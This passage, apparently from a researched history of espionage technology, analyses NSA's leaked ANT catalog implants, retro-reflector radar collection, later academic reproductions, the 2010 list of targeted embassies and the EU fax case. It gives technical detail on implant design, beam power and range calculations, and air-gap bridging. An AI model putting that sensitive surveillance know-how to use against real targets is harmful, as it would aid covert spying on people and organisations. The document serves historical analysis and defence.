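RAGEMASTER cost $30 per unit and was operational in July 2008, and the NSA made units as needed. The equipment used with it was getting old. CTX4000 still worked but was near the end of its service life, and the NSA was maintaining NIGHTWATCH only until a system called VIEWPLATE replaced it.

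NSA and GCHQ were jointly developing a new radar, PHOTOANGLO, which they hoped to have ready by the end of 2008 at $40,000 a unit. It was to weigh less than 10 pounds (4.5 kg) and fit in a slim briefcase. Its maximum bandwidth was 450 MHz, ten times that of CTX4000. The agencies may have wanted the extra bandwidth to read larger screens. On a display of 1,600 by 1,200 dots at 60 frames a second, a row of alternating black and white dots produces a signal of about 81 MHz. If CTX4000 could pass video only up to 45 MHz, it would have blurred such fine detail.

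### Keystrokes, speech and a beacon

Three devices in catalog entries from April 2009 belonged to the NSA's ANGRYNEIGHBOR family of retro-reflectors. Each generated a square wave, a signal that alternates regularly between two levels, and used it to switch a transistor that modulated the reflected beam.

The square wave helped distinguish the implant's signal from the much larger reflection from the surroundings. If the beam has frequency f and the square wave has frequency s, the implant's signal comes back mainly at f + s and f − s. Walls and furniture reflect the beam at f, so a filter can separate the two. The EASYCHAIR Mark III of 1958 had used a similar intermediate signal.

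SURLYSPAWN captured keystrokes. It tapped the keyboard's data line and shifted the square wave's frequency up or down as the data changed, and the operator's equipment turned these shifts back into keystrokes. It worked with USB and older PS/2 keyboards, and NSA planned a version for laptops. NSA noted that someone had to touch the target computer only once and that SURLYSPAWN needed no software on it, so an antivirus scan would have had nothing to find.

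SURLYSPAWN could capture much more than the Soviet typewriter implants could, because a computer keyboard sends a distinct code for every key, including Shift and Backspace. The operator would not have had to guess letters from context.

LOUDAUTO was a room microphone that encoded speech in the timing of its pulses. It could pick up someone speaking at normal office volume more than 20 feet (6 m) away, though hiding it in an object might reduce this distance. The NSA did not say how far away the radar could be.

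The device drew about 15 microamperes at 3 volts. NSA wrote that the battery's own gradual loss of charge would limit its life more than this small current would. That can't be right for a typical lithium coin cell, which holds about 220 milliampere-hours and loses only about 1 percent of that a year by itself. LOUDAUTO would drain such a cell in

220 / 0.015 ≈ 14,700 hours

or about 20 months. NSA may have had a much larger battery in mind.

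TAWDRYYARD was a beacon that helped operators find and identify RAGEMASTER units, and it captured nothing itself. The radar could locate it "quite easily" within 50 feet (15 m). It used 8 microamperes at 2.5 volts, so a coin cell could power it for months or years. NSA was considering versions that would return GPS coordinates and a unique identifier. A beacon would be more useful when a cable had arrived in a shipment and the buyer had decided where to put it than when operators had planted the cable themselves and knew where it was.

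The 50 feet is not a reliable estimate of RAGEMASTER's range. A receiver can pick out a beacon's single steady tone with a very narrow filter, but video needs a wide band that lets in far more noise. However, RAGEMASTER may have reflected more strongly because it was in a long cable, and NIGHTWATCH could average frames to reduce the noise.

| Device | Function | Power | Stated range | Unit price | Status |
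|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CTX4000 | Radar | 2 W, or up to 1 kW with external amplifiers | None | Not given | Operational, near end of service life |
| PHOTOANGLO | Replacement radar | 2 W | None | $40,000 (planned) | In development |
| NIGHTWATCH | Rebuilding the screen | Not given | None | Not given | At end of service life |
| RAGEMASTER | Screen implant | Not given | None | $30 | Operational |
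| SURLYSPAWN | Keystroke implant | Not given | None | $30 | Processing unfinished |
| LOUDAUTO | Speech implant | 15 µA at 3 V | Over 20 feet (6 m), speaker to microphone | $30 | Processing unfinished |
| TAWDRYYARD | Beacon | 8 µA at 2.5 V | 50 feet (15 m), radar to beacon | $30 | Processing unfinished |

NSA was still developing the final signal processing for the three newer devices, but operators could already recover speech from LOUDAUTO with a commercial spectrum analyzer. NSA built LOUDAUTO and TAWDRYYARD entirely from commercial parts so that someone who found one could not trace it to the agency.

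### How strong the beam was

At distance d in free space, a transmitter of power P with an antenna of gain G produces a power density of

S = PG / (4πd²)

The catalog does not give the antenna's gain. If the gain were 10, CTX4000's own 2 watts would produce about 0.18 microwatts per square centimetre (µW/cm²) at a target 30 metres away. With external amplifiers raising the power to 1 kilowatt, it would produce about 88 µW/cm².

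The western beam of the Moscow Signal reached about 5 µW/cm². At 30 metres, the CTX4000 beam would be about 28 times weaker than that with 2 watts of power and about 18 times stronger with 1 kilowatt. It would need about 57 watts to match the Moscow beam at that distance.

A rough calculation suggests that 2 watts could still be enough. Suppose that the beam is at 1.5 GHz and that the changing part of the implant's reflection corresponds to a radar cross-section σ of 0.01 square metres, somewhat less than that of a half-wave antenna. By the radar equation, the receiver 30 metres away gets back

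P_r = (2 × 10² × 0.2² × 0.01) / ((4π)³ × 30⁴) ≈ 5 × 10⁻¹¹ watts

The thermal noise in a 45 MHz band is about 1.8 × 10⁻¹³ watts, so the signal is about 280 times as strong. If walls cut the signal to a hundredth over the round trip, that ratio falls to about 3, which would make a poor picture. Averaging for one second, or 60 frames, raises the ratio to about 170. Actual results would be worse, because real receivers add noise and some of the transmitted beam leaks directly into them.

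Raising the power from 2 watts to 1 kilowatt, a factor of 500, increases the range by a factor of only 4.7. The stronger beam is also easier to notice and more likely to overload the radar's receiver. An operator would usually do better to move closer or average more frames, and to use the amplifier only for a target behind thick walls.

A basic detector like the one Bezjian carried through Spaso House in 1952 could detect even the 2-watt beam, since a half-wave antenna at the target would collect about 9 microwatts from it. But an office in 2008 contained many more transmitters. A mobile phone sending 1 watt from 3 metres away produces about 0.9 µW/cm², five times the beam's power density. A detector that responds to any strong signal would go off constantly, so a sweep team would need a spectrum analyzer to pick out the beam as a steady tone.

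### Implants with their own radio

A retro-reflector on a cable returns only what passes through that cable. The catalog's radio implants could also send commands into the target, and most could reach data elsewhere on the computer or its network. The implants needed much more complicated electronics, but they could draw power from the equipment they were hidden in.

COTTONMOUTH-I fitted inside an ordinary USB plug and contained a small computer, a USB hub and a radio transceiver called HOWLERMONKEY. It was designed to load NSA software onto the target computer, exchange data with the computer over the USB connection and send the data out by radio. It could bridge an air gap, the physical separation between a secure computer and any outside network. One version was permanently attached to a keyboard.

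COTTONMOUTH-III had similar parts in a double connector that combined USB and network sockets. COTTONMOUTH-II split them up, with a USB hub hidden in a double USB socket and a longer-range radio relay elsewhere in the computer's case. Fifty COTTONMOUTH-II units cost $200,000, or $4,000 each, although the NSA said the device still needed work before deployment.

FIREWALK was hidden in a similar network socket and worked on Ethernet, the standard wiring for office networks. It could copy traffic from a gigabit link and insert packets. An operator could use it to set up a tunnel between the target's network and the NSA's operations center, bypassing any firewall or air gap. It could filter the traffic before sending it, presumably because a small radio could not carry a full gigabit a second. Fifty units cost $537,000, or $10,740 each, about 360 times the price of RAGEMASTER.

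These implants could pass data to one another. FIREWALK could relay its traffic through several compatible devices to a receiver beyond its own radio range. The catalog gives no distance for a single hop and describes HOWLERMONKEY only as short to medium range.

The hardware implant used with IRONCHEF, called WAGONBED, went into an HP ProLiant server. It had a two-way radio and was connected to a simple internal bus that chips on the motherboard use to exchange data. IRONCHEF was a modification to the BIOS, the built-in program that starts the computer. If the server's owner removed NSA's spying software, operators could use IRONCHEF and the radio to find out why it was gone and reinstall it from a listening post, so wiping the disk would not have cleaned the server.

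Several of these products were unfinished. In August 2008, FIREWALK was available only as a prototype, and the NSA expected COTTONMOUTH-I to be ready in January 2009 and COTTONMOUTH-III in May 2009. Of the implants described here, only IRONCHEF was marked ready for immediate delivery.

SOMBERKNAVE, an NSA program for Windows XP, used the target computer's own Wi-Fi hardware when the owner was not using it, so the agency did not have to install a radio. If an access point with an internet connection was nearby, the program could send data out from a computer that its owner believed was isolated.

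### The evidence for interdiction

The NSA planned to deliver some of its implants by interdiction, which is probably how the KGB got its implants into the embassy's typewriters. The IRONCHEF entry lists interdiction as the way to install both the hardware and the software.

Two other entries are better evidence that NSA did this. BULLDOZER was a hardware implant that went into a desktop computer's expansion slot. GINSU was the software that restored NSA's spying program if the owner removed it. The GINSU entry lists only interdiction as the method for installing BULLDOZER and gives GINSU's status as "Released / Deployed". GINSU would be useless without BULLDOZER, so its deployment implies that NSA had already intercepted at least one computer.

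DEITYBOUNCE, which modified the BIOS of Dell servers, has the same status. But the NSA could install it remotely or through interdiction, so its deployment does not show that anyone intercepted a server. According to the entry, a person without technical training could install it with a USB stick, so an interception team would not have needed an engineer for every delivery.

NSA also seems to have used the word "deployed" deliberately, since it marked GOPHERSET and MONKEYCALENDAR, two implants for the SIM cards in mobile phones, as released but not deployed. Still, the GINSU entry doesn't give a number of computers, a date or a target. IRONCHEF's status, "ready for immediate delivery", shows only that NSA could supply it.

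### What outsiders have reproduced

The catalog outlined the devices well enough for engineers to test whether they could work. Michael Ossmann, who designs software-defined radios, was the first to do so publicly. Brian (2014), in *Hackers use Snowden leaks to reverse-engineer NSA surveillance devices*, reported that Ossmann and his team had recreated two of the catalog's devices, one for a monitor connector and one for a keyboard cable.

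Ossmann demonstrated retro-reflectors at the DEF CON hacker conference in Las Vegas on 8 August 2014. In his abstract, in DEF CON's *The NSA Playset* (2014), he promised to give some away. He told Motherboard, in *Let's Play NSA! The Hackers Open-Sourcing Top Secret Spy Tools*, that he wanted to show people how easy they were to make. Granier and colleagues list his targets as a VGA monitor, a PS/2 keyboard line at 16,700 symbols a second and a slow USB link at 1.5 million symbols a second.

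Others worked on the radio implants. Ossmann (2014) announced on his blog that Josh Datko and Teddy Reed would present a home-made version of WAGONBED at the same conference.

These demonstrations showed that the principle worked but did not measure its limits. In 2018, Wakabayashi and colleagues tried to measure them with about $5,000 worth of equipment. They put a transistor in a one-metre test cable, sent a known pattern through it at 2 million bits a second, and moved the antennas gradually away. At 10 metres they read 29 of 31 bits correctly, and at 11 metres they received nothing usable. In a separate test at 1 metre, they could read 10 million bits a second but not 20 million. They did not show that 10 million bits a second was possible at 10 metres.

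A real keyboard was harder to read. They read a USB keyboard without error from up to 1 metre away and got 96 of 97 characters right at 1.5 metres. At 2 metres their software could not find the start of the data, so they recovered no characters. The fourth-power rule applies here, so going from 1.5 to 2 metres would cut the signal to about 32 percent. They partly explained the sudden failure by the inverse-square rule, which would leave about 56 percent. They also had great difficulty choosing the right frequency and antenna position, because both depended on the surroundings. NSA's operators would have faced the same problem without being able to inspect the room.

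Kinugawa, Fujimoto and Hayashi (2019) showed in *Electromagnetic Information Extortion from Electronic Devices Using Interceptor and Its Countermeasure* that an implant and a beam could force a device to leak information. According to Granier and colleagues, the targets included a VGA link at about 47 million symbols a second and a digital audio line at 2 million.

Analog sound is harder to capture, because the implant has to preserve the shape of a wave that goes above and below zero. Wang, Shi and colleagues (2024), in *Wireless Eavesdropping on Wired Audio with Radio-frequency Retroreflector Attack*, used a type of transistor that responds to both halves of the wave, in an implant less than 3 mm across. They hid it in an earphone wire and recorded the reflection through a wall, 1.5 metres away. The reflection was badly distorted, so they trained a neural network to reconstruct the original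 sound, and could then recognize 95 percent of short spoken commands. This method captures the remote speaker in an online call, whose voice a room microphone would miss if the listener wore earphones.

The most recent advances come from Granier and colleagues at the University of Rennes. Besides their 3-metre office test on an Ethernet cable, they recovered test packets at 4 metres in a shielded chamber, with about one bit in a hundred wrong. In the office test, an error rate of one bit in ten would leave only about 43 percent of bytes undamaged if the errors were independent. Their equipment's memory also filled after about 2 milliseconds of recording, so they have not yet shown that anyone could monitor an office for a day.

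Granier and Sarrazin (2026), in *Radio-Frequency Retroreflector Attacks*, overcame one limitation of RAGEMASTER by using several implants in a VGA cable. The implants sit in slightly different places, so their reflections return with different phases, which lets a receiver separate the colours and reconstruct the full picture. In another experiment, they focused an adjustable antenna on a transmitter behind 50 cm of material that scatters radio waves. The antenna gained about 15 decibels over an ordinary horn, or roughly 32 times the power. This technique might help a collector whose beam has to pass through a cluttered building.

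The Rennes group transmitted only about 20 milliwatts, so the short distances in these tests do not show how far NSA could reach. CTX4000 produced 2 watts, 100 times as much, which under the fourth-power rule would extend a 3-metre range to about 9.5 metres. One kilowatt would extend it to about 45 metres, if the beam did not overwhelm the receiver. A still screen should be readable from farther away than network traffic, because NIGHTWATCH could average many frames, while each network packet normally passes only once.

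The longest distance in the recent experiments came from illumination without an implant. Yan, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Injected and Leaked*, recovered intelligible speech from headphones up to 30 metres away, and they could also do it through walls at shorter range. The method relies on the same nonlinear behaviour of semiconductors that lets a sweep team find hidden electronics. An amplifier's output contains a small term bv², where v is the voltage at its input. If that voltage is the sum of the audio signal a and the radio beam r, then

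b(a + r)² = ba² + br² + 2bar

The last term is the beam multiplied by the audio. Its frequency is close to the beam's, where the device's wires radiate much better than at audio frequencies. Yan and colleagues tested 11 household devices, and most leaked something useful at more than 2 metres.

Their result shows that illuminating unmodified equipment can work at a useful range, at least against sound, and that a collector doesn't always need to intercept a shipment. It does not extend directly to screens or networks. Audio takes up less than 20 kHz, so the receiver can reject nearly all the noise that a receiver with enough bandwidth for a 45 MHz video signal would let in.

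Defenders cannot rely only on measures against passive collection, because shielding meant to suppress a device's own emissions does not address a beam from outside (Awal and Rahman, 2026, *ShieldBypass*). An implant hidden in a cable is hard to see, but it may change how the equipment behaves. Kinugawa and colleagues looked for such changes in the device and in the radio environment around it. The change is more obvious when the Rennes implant uses the spare wires of an unshielded network cable as its antenna, because the connection drops from a gigabit to 100 megabits a second, which software at either end can detect.

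## NSA close-access collection against foreign missions in the United States

The leaked catalog described NSA's devices but not their targets. *Close Access SIGADS*, an internal NSA list dated 10 September 2010, names embassies and United Nations missions that the agency was targeting in Washington and New York. It also gives a code word and a short definition for each method.

Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor, took the list when he fled the United States. Der Spiegel and the Guardian described it in the summer of 2013. Later that year, Le Monde published the French entries and L'Espresso the Italian ones. The journalist Glenn Greenwald released a much fuller version on 13 May 2014, the date given in the ACLU's *Close Access SIGADS* (2014).

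Even Greenwald's version seems incomplete. L'Espresso's copy has two lines that Greenwald's lacks, one for a New York site marked "COOP" and one for a separate source called STARRUBY. *Espionage on Indian Missions* (2013), from India's Ministry of External Affairs, cited press reports of 38 targeted missions, but Greenwald's version lists only 25 sites and omits Turkey, which the news report *US intelligence targeted Italy and France embassies* named as a target. The heading for overseas collection has no entries.

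The United States and its four closest intelligence partners label their intercept facilities with signals intelligence activity designators (SIGADs), of which 504 were active in March 2013, according to *SIGINT Activity Designators (SIGADs)*. The NSA used the designator US-3136 for all its close-access collection inside the United States, adding two letters for each combination of place and method. US-3136XJ, for example, meant collection from emanations at the European Union's mission in Washington.

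The list is therefore good evidence that NSA had assigned its collectors to target specific buildings using specific methods. It gives no start dates, distances or quantities, so it doesn't show whether a source produced one readable page or thousands.

### What the code words meant

The published version has 50 entries, which use seven code words.

| Code word | What NSA collected | Entries | Did it need an implant? |
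|---|---|---|---|
| HIGHLANDS | Data from implants | 19 | Yes |
| VAGRANT | Computer screens | 12 | Not always |
| LIFESAVER | Copies of hard drives | 12 | Not necessarily |
| MINERALIZE | Data from an implant on a local computer network | 2 | Yes |
| MAGNETIC | Magnetic emanations, with a sensor | 2 | Not stated |
| PBX | Data from an office telephone switch | 2 | Not stated |
| DROPMIRE | Emanations, particularly from laser printers | 1 | No |

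At least 21 entries relied on implants, while only the DROPMIRE entry clearly relied on emanations alone. If all the VAGRANT and MAGNETIC entries also relied on emanations alone, there would be 15 such entries, but that is unlikely.

VAGRANT could involve a retro-reflector in the monitor cable and a radar to illuminate it. But NIGHTWATCH, the PC that rebuilt the picture, also accepted a signal from what NSA called a "general-purpose receiver". If the monitor's emanations were strong enough, this would have let operators read the screen without a beam or an implant. They could also illuminate an unmodified monitor. The list doesn't distinguish between these methods.

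The MAGNETIC sensors must have been very close to their targets. The field from a small source weakens with the cube of distance, so a sensor at 9 metres, about the limit Boak gave, would receive only 1/729 of the field at 1 metre. Someone probably had to put the sensor in the room or just behind a wall, even if nobody touched the target machine. NSA did not identify the equipment it was listening to.

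The word "implant" is also ambiguous, because the NSA used it for both spying software and hidden devices. L'Espresso noted that the list does not specify which kind HIGHLANDS involved. An agent might have loaded software onto a computer during a brief visit and left no device behind.

NSA defined LIFESAVER only as imaging a hard drive, which does not require an implant. Anyone alone with a computer can do it, and copying a 160-gigabyte drive at 60 megabytes a second takes about 45 minutes. IBTimes UK, however, described LIFESAVER bugs inside India's UN mission that could have sent NSA everything on the office computers' hard drives. Another code word, CUSTOMS, covered "Customs opportunities (not LIFESAVER)", which suggests that NSA copied some of the drives while computers were passing through customs.

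NSA also defined several methods that do not appear in any published entry. OCEAN was an optical system for reading computer screens, and BLACKHEART meant collection from an FBI implant. DEWSWEEPER tapped a computer's USB connection and sent the data out by radio. RADON could inject packets into an Ethernet network, much like the FIREWALK implant in the catalog. The definitions do not establish that NSA used these methods against the missions on the list.

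### Which missions appear

The targets were the missions and offices of 16 governments and the EU. An asterisk marks targets that NSA had dropped or planned to drop soon.

| Target | Washington | New York |
|---|---|---|
| Brazil | Implants, hard drives | Implants, screens, hard drives |
| Bulgaria* | Implants | — |
| Colombia* | — | Hard drives (trade bureau) |
| European Union | Implants, network implant, DROPMIRE | Implants, hard drives |
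| France | Implants, telephone switch | Implants, screens |
| Georgia* | Implants, screens | — |
| Greece | Implants, hard drives, telephone switch | Implants, hard drives |
| India* | Embassy: implants, screens, hard drives; annex: implants, screens | Implants, screens, hard drives, magnetic sensor |
| Italy* | Implants, hard drives | — |
| Japan* | — | Implants, network implant, screens, magnetic sensor |
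| Mexico* | — | Hard drives |
| Slovakia* | Implants, screens | — |
| South Africa* | — | Implants, screens (UN mission and consulate) |
| South Korea* | — | Screens |
| Taiwan* | — | Screens (representative office) |
| Venezuela* | Hard drives | Hard drives |
| Vietnam* | Implants | Implants, screens |

Many of these governments were American allies. Russia, China and Iran do not appear, though the NSA may have listed them elsewhere or journalists may have withheld their entries.

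NSA usually combined methods. Ten of the twelve sites where it collected screens also had HIGHLANDS implants. A screen shows what someone is reading at the time, while an implant in a computer might retrieve files that nobody has open. But an implant can stop working when the owner replaces the computer or reinstalls its software, so a second method would have been a useful backup.

Of the 50 entries, 31 have asterisks, including ten of the twelve for screens and both for magnetic sensors. NSA marked either all of a country's entries or none of them, so the asterisks probably don't mean that collection from emanations was failing. NSA told readers to check the "authorities status" of the marked targets, so the reason may have been the expiry of legal permission or a change in priorities. By September 2010, the only targets without asterisks were Brazil, the EU, France and Greece.

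### The encrypted fax machine

NSA used three methods against the EU's Washington mission, which it codenamed MAGOTHY. The DROPMIRE entry was the only one of its kind on the published list. In an earlier slide, from 2007, NSA identified the target as the Cryptofax: "DROPMIRE implanted on the Cryptofax at the EU embassy".

An encrypted fax machine, like a cipher machine, has to handle plaintext. It decrypts each incoming page before printing it, so the printer's emanations could expose the page. Outgoing pages normally pass only through the scanner, though some machines can also print copies.

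The Guardian, which published the slide, concluded that NSA had put a bug in the fax machine. But the slide also included a noisy picture of a page of text, which Markus Kuhn examined in *Eavesdropping a fax machine* (2013), a post on Light Blue Touchpaper, a Cambridge University security blog. He noticed that the vertical edges of the letters appeared as bright lines, while most of the horizontal edges were missing.

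A laser printer could produce exactly this effect. Its laser draws the page one dot at a time, line by line, and switches on or off wherever the page changes between black and white. Each switch sends a short radio pulse from the cable that powers the laser. Kuhn simulated the picture that a receiver would build from these pulses. In simplified form, its brightness at each point is

b(x, y) = |I(x + 1, y) − I(x, y)| + n(x, y)

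where I is 1 for a black dot and 0 for a white one, x is the position along a line, y is the line number and n is noise. In the horizontal bars of an E, each black dot has another black dot beside it, so the difference is 0 and the bar disappears except at its ends. The vertical stroke remains as two bright lines.

A fax normally prints only once, so an eavesdropper can't average repeated copies as they can with a computer screen. But at 300 dots per inch, a vertical stroke 3 mm high crosses about 35 lines, and its pulses line up from one line to the next. This in effect gives the eavesdropper about 35 samples of the same edge, which improves the signal-to-noise ratio by about 15 decibels. This may be why large letters were legible in such a noisy picture.

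The letters also leaned backwards, as they would if the eavesdropper had set the line rate slightly wrong. With 2,500 dots to a line, an error of one part in 10,000 moves each line a quarter of a dot relative to the one before, which tilts the letters by about 14 degrees. Kuhn wrote that he would have expected the NSA to correct this automatically.

The noise is evidence against an ordinary bug, because a transmitter inside the machine could have sent a perfect copy of the page. Kuhn suggested other things that "implanted" might mean:

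- NSA could have strengthened the machine's natural leakage by removing shielding or filters, or by rerouting a ground wire so that it formed a loop antenna. This would leave no extra electronics to find.
- It could have hidden a receiver within a few metres, perhaps on the same power circuit, and sent the recordings on to a more distant post.
- It could have aimed microwaves at the machine, perhaps through a window, and read the reflection.

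The hidden receiver fits the documents best. NSA's 2010 definitions describe DROPMIRE as passive collection with an antenna and as printer collection that was "**NOT** implanted". A receiver beside the fax machine would fit both descriptions, and someone in 2007 could have loosely called it an implant.

NSA may still have used illumination, because it listed DROPMIRE as one of the main uses of its CTX4000 radar, although using a radar beam is not passive collection. The CTX4000 had adjustable filters that could remove the slower changes in the reflected beam and leave only the edges of letters. Without this filtering, the letters would probably appear solid, since the reflection would differ for as long as the laser stayed on or off. NSA may have used the code word for several techniques, or its meaning may have changed between 2007 and 2010.

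The picture shows that somebody could recover text this way, but it might have come from a test on another machine. Even if it came from the EU's fax, it would prove only that the NSA had read part of one page.

### Beyond the list

Early news reports described methods that the published list does not assign to the EU. The Moscow Times, summarizing Der Spiegel, reported that NSA had listened to conversations and telephone calls, and SecurityWeek reported microphones in the Washington building. The list has no code word for room microphones, and it records access to a telephone switch only at the French and Greek embassies. HIGHLANDS could have included microphones, and Der Spiegel may have relied on other documents, but the entries do not confirm either report. *US intelligence targeted Italy and France embassies* also linked the fax machine to an operation called PERDIDO, which was NSA's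 name for the EU mission in New York.

Two months later, in *Codename ‘Apalachee’*, Poitras, Rosenbach and Stark (2013) gave an account that matches the list more closely. They reported bugs in both EU missions, copied hard drives in New York and a tap on the internal network in Washington. They also quoted an NSA presentation, which is better evidence of actual access. An encrypted virtual private network (VPN) linked the two missions' computer systems. When the NSA lost access to one mission, it could get back in through the other, and its technicians wrote that they had done this "several times when we got locked out of Magothy".

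With the DROPMIRE antenna, NSA could have read only what the fax machine printed, but its network access let it move from one building's network to another's in a different city. The VPN's encryption did not prevent this because NSA already controlled computers at one end.

The EU's UN delegation moved to new offices in New York in September 2012. Poitras and colleagues reported that NSA obtained the floor plans, enlarged the sections showing the servers and renamed the site APALACHEE. The plans show that NSA was preparing to target the offices. *NSA spied on UN* (Goebel, 2013) cites Der Spiegel as reporting that the spying continued after the move, but neither article describes a device in the new building.

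Some evidence also suggests that the operations against France produced results. An NSA document from June 2010 called the bugging of French missions in Washington and New York a "success story", according to DW's *NSA 'spied on' French allies* (2013). Information Security Buzz reported that NSA had taken screenshots from computer monitors in UN offices. The screenshots are consistent with the VAGRANT entry for France's UN mission, but spying software could also have taken them.

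### The American and European responses

The European Commission, the EU's executive, immediately raised the reports with American officials in Washington and Brussels, who said they were checking whether the information was accurate. Martin Schulz, the president of the European Parliament, demanded a full explanation, DW reported. Viviane Reding, the EU's justice commissioner, said the two sides could not negotiate a trade agreement if there was any suspicion that one was spying on the other's negotiators. Some members of the European Parliament threatened to suspend the talks, and an EU delegation travelled to Washington to confront the Americans.

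On 9 August 2013 President Barack Obama said the surveillance programs were meant to prevent terrorist attacks and that the government had no interest in anything else. That aim does not seem to explain the operations against the EU and friendly governments. A White House spokeswoman later told Der Spiegel that the United States would respond through diplomatic channels, and that it gathered intelligence abroad like any other nation. She neither confirmed nor denied the operations in Washington and New York, which took place inside the United States. Poitras and colleagues point out that the United States signed an agreement with the UN in 1947 ruling out undercover operations against the organization.

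The Indian government also complained. In December 2013 it told parliament that it had raised the reports with senior American officials and was still waiting for a substantive reply. It said its agencies regularly audited the missions' computer and communications systems.

The EU ordered an investigation, and technicians searched for bugs and checked the computer network. By August 2013, the New York delegation had installed new security systems, and visitors to its working area had to pass through a series of bulletproof glass doors, each opening only after the previous one had locked. These doors would make it harder to install an implant or copy a hard drive, but they would not block emanations or keep the NSA out of the network if it still had access through Washington. The EU has not published any findings about the fax machine or shown a device recovered from either mission.

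## How reliable the public record is

Public knowledge of these eight cases comes from official historians, a retired intelligence officer, leakers and the press. These sources differed in what they had seen firsthand, what they hoped to gain and how much they could publish. Several of the disputes described earlier, such as the one over the frequency of the Great Seal bug, probably began when somebody wrote about a device without examining it.

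### Two versions of one lecture

NSA's 1972 article is largely a shortened version of the TEMPEST lecture that Boak gave in 1966, so readers can compare what different reviewers removed. NSA released the article on 27 September 2007. It kept the headings "Seismics", "Flooding" and "Anomalies" but deleted the text under them. Somebody requested the lectures that December, and NSA released a heavily cut version a year later. On 25 December 2008, a reader commenting on a blog post by Schneier (2008) noticed that NSA had blacked out a paragraph in the lectures that it had already published in the article.

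The lectures then went to the Interagency Security Classification Appeals Panel, which can overrule an agency's decision to withhold a document. The panel released a much fuller text on 14 October 2015, nearly eight years after the original request. The release was inevitable because much of the missing TEMPEST material had already been published in the article, according to Cryptosmith's *NSA re-releases Boak's Lectures*.

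The most important addition to the article is Boak's explanation of anomalies, the traces of plaintext that might travel with the encrypted signal. This is almost certainly the subject of the text that NSA cut under the heading of that name. Boak said he knew of no proven case, and the lines after that statement are still blank.

Boak told his students that he had described eight phenomena, but the released text seems to explain only six: radiation through space, conduction, magnetic fields, power-line modulation, sound and anomalies. Seismics and flooding would make eight, though he may have counted differently. He also mentioned about half a dozen less important phenomena without describing them. If the count of six is right, NSA has explained only six of the roughly fourteen kinds of leak it knew about.

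The lectures also show how little NSA knew about its opponents. A Soviet trawler had waited for months off Guam, where the United States based B-52 bombers and Navy ships. Boak could not tell his class whether the crew was only recording unencrypted messages or could also exploit compromising emanations.

Information blanked out in one release may already be public in another. In the article, NSA named Prague, Budapest, Warsaw and Moscow as cities where Americans had found microphones that could have picked up cipher machines. Eight years later, the panel's version of the lectures left the names out. Two other documents, from the early 1960s, were still secret in 2014. The National Security Archive (2014), a research institute that collects declassified documents, was appealing against NSA's refusal to release them.

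Boak is a good witness on American tests. He had worked in the field for about twenty years and had read some of Bell's wartime records. His audience had security clearances, so he could be frank about failures. But he was also telling stories to a class, and he introduced the Signal Corps' reply to Bell as something its officers "are alleged to have said". He knew much less about foreign collectors, and in the 1981 sequel he recalled that NSA's "essential ignorance" of hostile operations had become embarrassing by the early 1970s.

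Maneki described the typewriter implants from the engineers' reports, but for the search and its effects she relied heavily on interviews that NSA historians recorded between 1996 and 2009, mostly with agency staff. Many of these staff were proud of the project, which makes her account less reliable on NSA's quarrels with other agencies.

### Peter Wright's other claims

Peter Wright knew the British operations first-hand, but he had reasons to make his memoir dramatic. MI5 had refused to count 14 years of earlier government service towards his pension, which left him with 60 percent of what he had expected. He also wanted to prove that Roger Hollis, a former head of MI5, had been a Soviet spy. According to a government memorandum of July 1981, reproduced by The National Archives, Wright had not been among those who said they thought Hollis guilty at the time.

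According to the same memorandum, Wright was probably the main source for the journalist Chapman Pincher's book on the Hollis affair. Pincher's book came out six years before *Spycatcher*, but where the two books agree, Wright may be the source for both.

Peter Wright's account of the Great Seal bug exaggerated his own part, and some of his other claims are less reliable still. In *Spycatcher* he wrote that thirty MI5 officers had approved a plot against Prime Minister Harold Wilson. When the BBC questioned him in October 1988, he reduced the number to eight or nine, then agreed that only one had been serious about joining him. He called that part of the book "unreliable". The exchange appears in MI5's *The 'Wilson Plot'*, which also reports that two official inquiries found no plot. MI5 had an interest in that conclusion, but Wright's admissions to the BBC are strong evidence against the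 figure of thirty.

In the blog post *HASP*, Percy found several errors in a single sentence of *Spycatcher* about wartime Soviet messages. Wright wrote that the Americans had all the Soviet radio traffic to and from the United States, but most of those messages went by commercial cable. He also wrote that GCHQ stopped and restarted its work on Soviet traffic during the war, but the agency did not yet have that name, and other British units had continued to intercept Soviet signals. Percy later added a reader's correction that some "cables" travelled part of the way by radio, which makes Wright's first mistake a little less serious.

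These errors concern events before Wright joined MI5 in 1955. He is more believable about the telephone in the Egyptian embassy and the French cable, because that was his own technical work. He was much less likely to know why Eden withdrew from Suez.

The British government's attempt to suppress *Spycatcher* doesn't help establish which parts of the book are true. The government went to court in Australia in 1985 and lost its last appeal in Britain in October 1988, after spending about £3 million. It refused to answer the defendants' questions about Wright's allegations, calling the questions "vexatious and irrelevant", and the courts never had to decide whether ENGULF or STOCKADE happened as he described. The publicity helped sell more than two million copies, which spread his version of both operations.

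In the 2025 CIA review, David Robarge, the agency's chief historian, criticized Tim Tate's book about the affair for too often using Wright's memoir as its only direct source on MI5's activities. But Robarge accepted Wright's version of the Great Seal story and described the plot against Wilson as fact. The review carries a notice that its opinions are the author's own, so its publication in a CIA journal is not official confirmation.

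### How the NSA catalog became public

Jacob Appelbaum, an American computer-security researcher, co-wrote Der Spiegel's story on the catalog and presented pages from the catalog at a hacker conference in Hamburg the next day. The magazine did not identify its source. Many readers assumed it was Edward Snowden, whose documents Der Spiegel had been publishing for months, and New Scientist credited "Snowden leaks" in a headline about Ossmann's experiments.

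James Bamford, a journalist who has written several books about the NSA, concluded that someone other than Snowden had probably leaked the catalog. He searched Snowden's archive in 2014 and found no reference to it, and Snowden would not discuss it with him. If Bamford was right, nobody outside a small circle knows who chose the pages or whether any are missing.

The catalog shares code words such as VAGRANT and DROPMIRE with NSA's 2010 list of targeted missions. This overlap is limited evidence that the catalog is genuine, because newspapers had already published parts of the list by December 2013 and a forger could have copied the words.

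Better evidence appeared in August 2016, when a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published hacking tools that included JETPLOW, which the catalog had described as an implant for Cisco firewalls. The Intercept, an American news site, found that another of the tools contained a 16-character string that also appeared in an unpublished NSA manual from Snowden's archive. This makes it very likely that the tools came from NSA and that the catalog described at least one real product. The leak does not directly confirm the retro-reflectors, but engineers outside NSA have shown that such devices work.

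The NSA wrote the catalog to interest operators in its products, so the descriptions may be optimistic. The 2010 list was not meant to promote anything, and its source is known, but journalists decided which entries to publish, and the versions they published differ.

### The press and the typewriters

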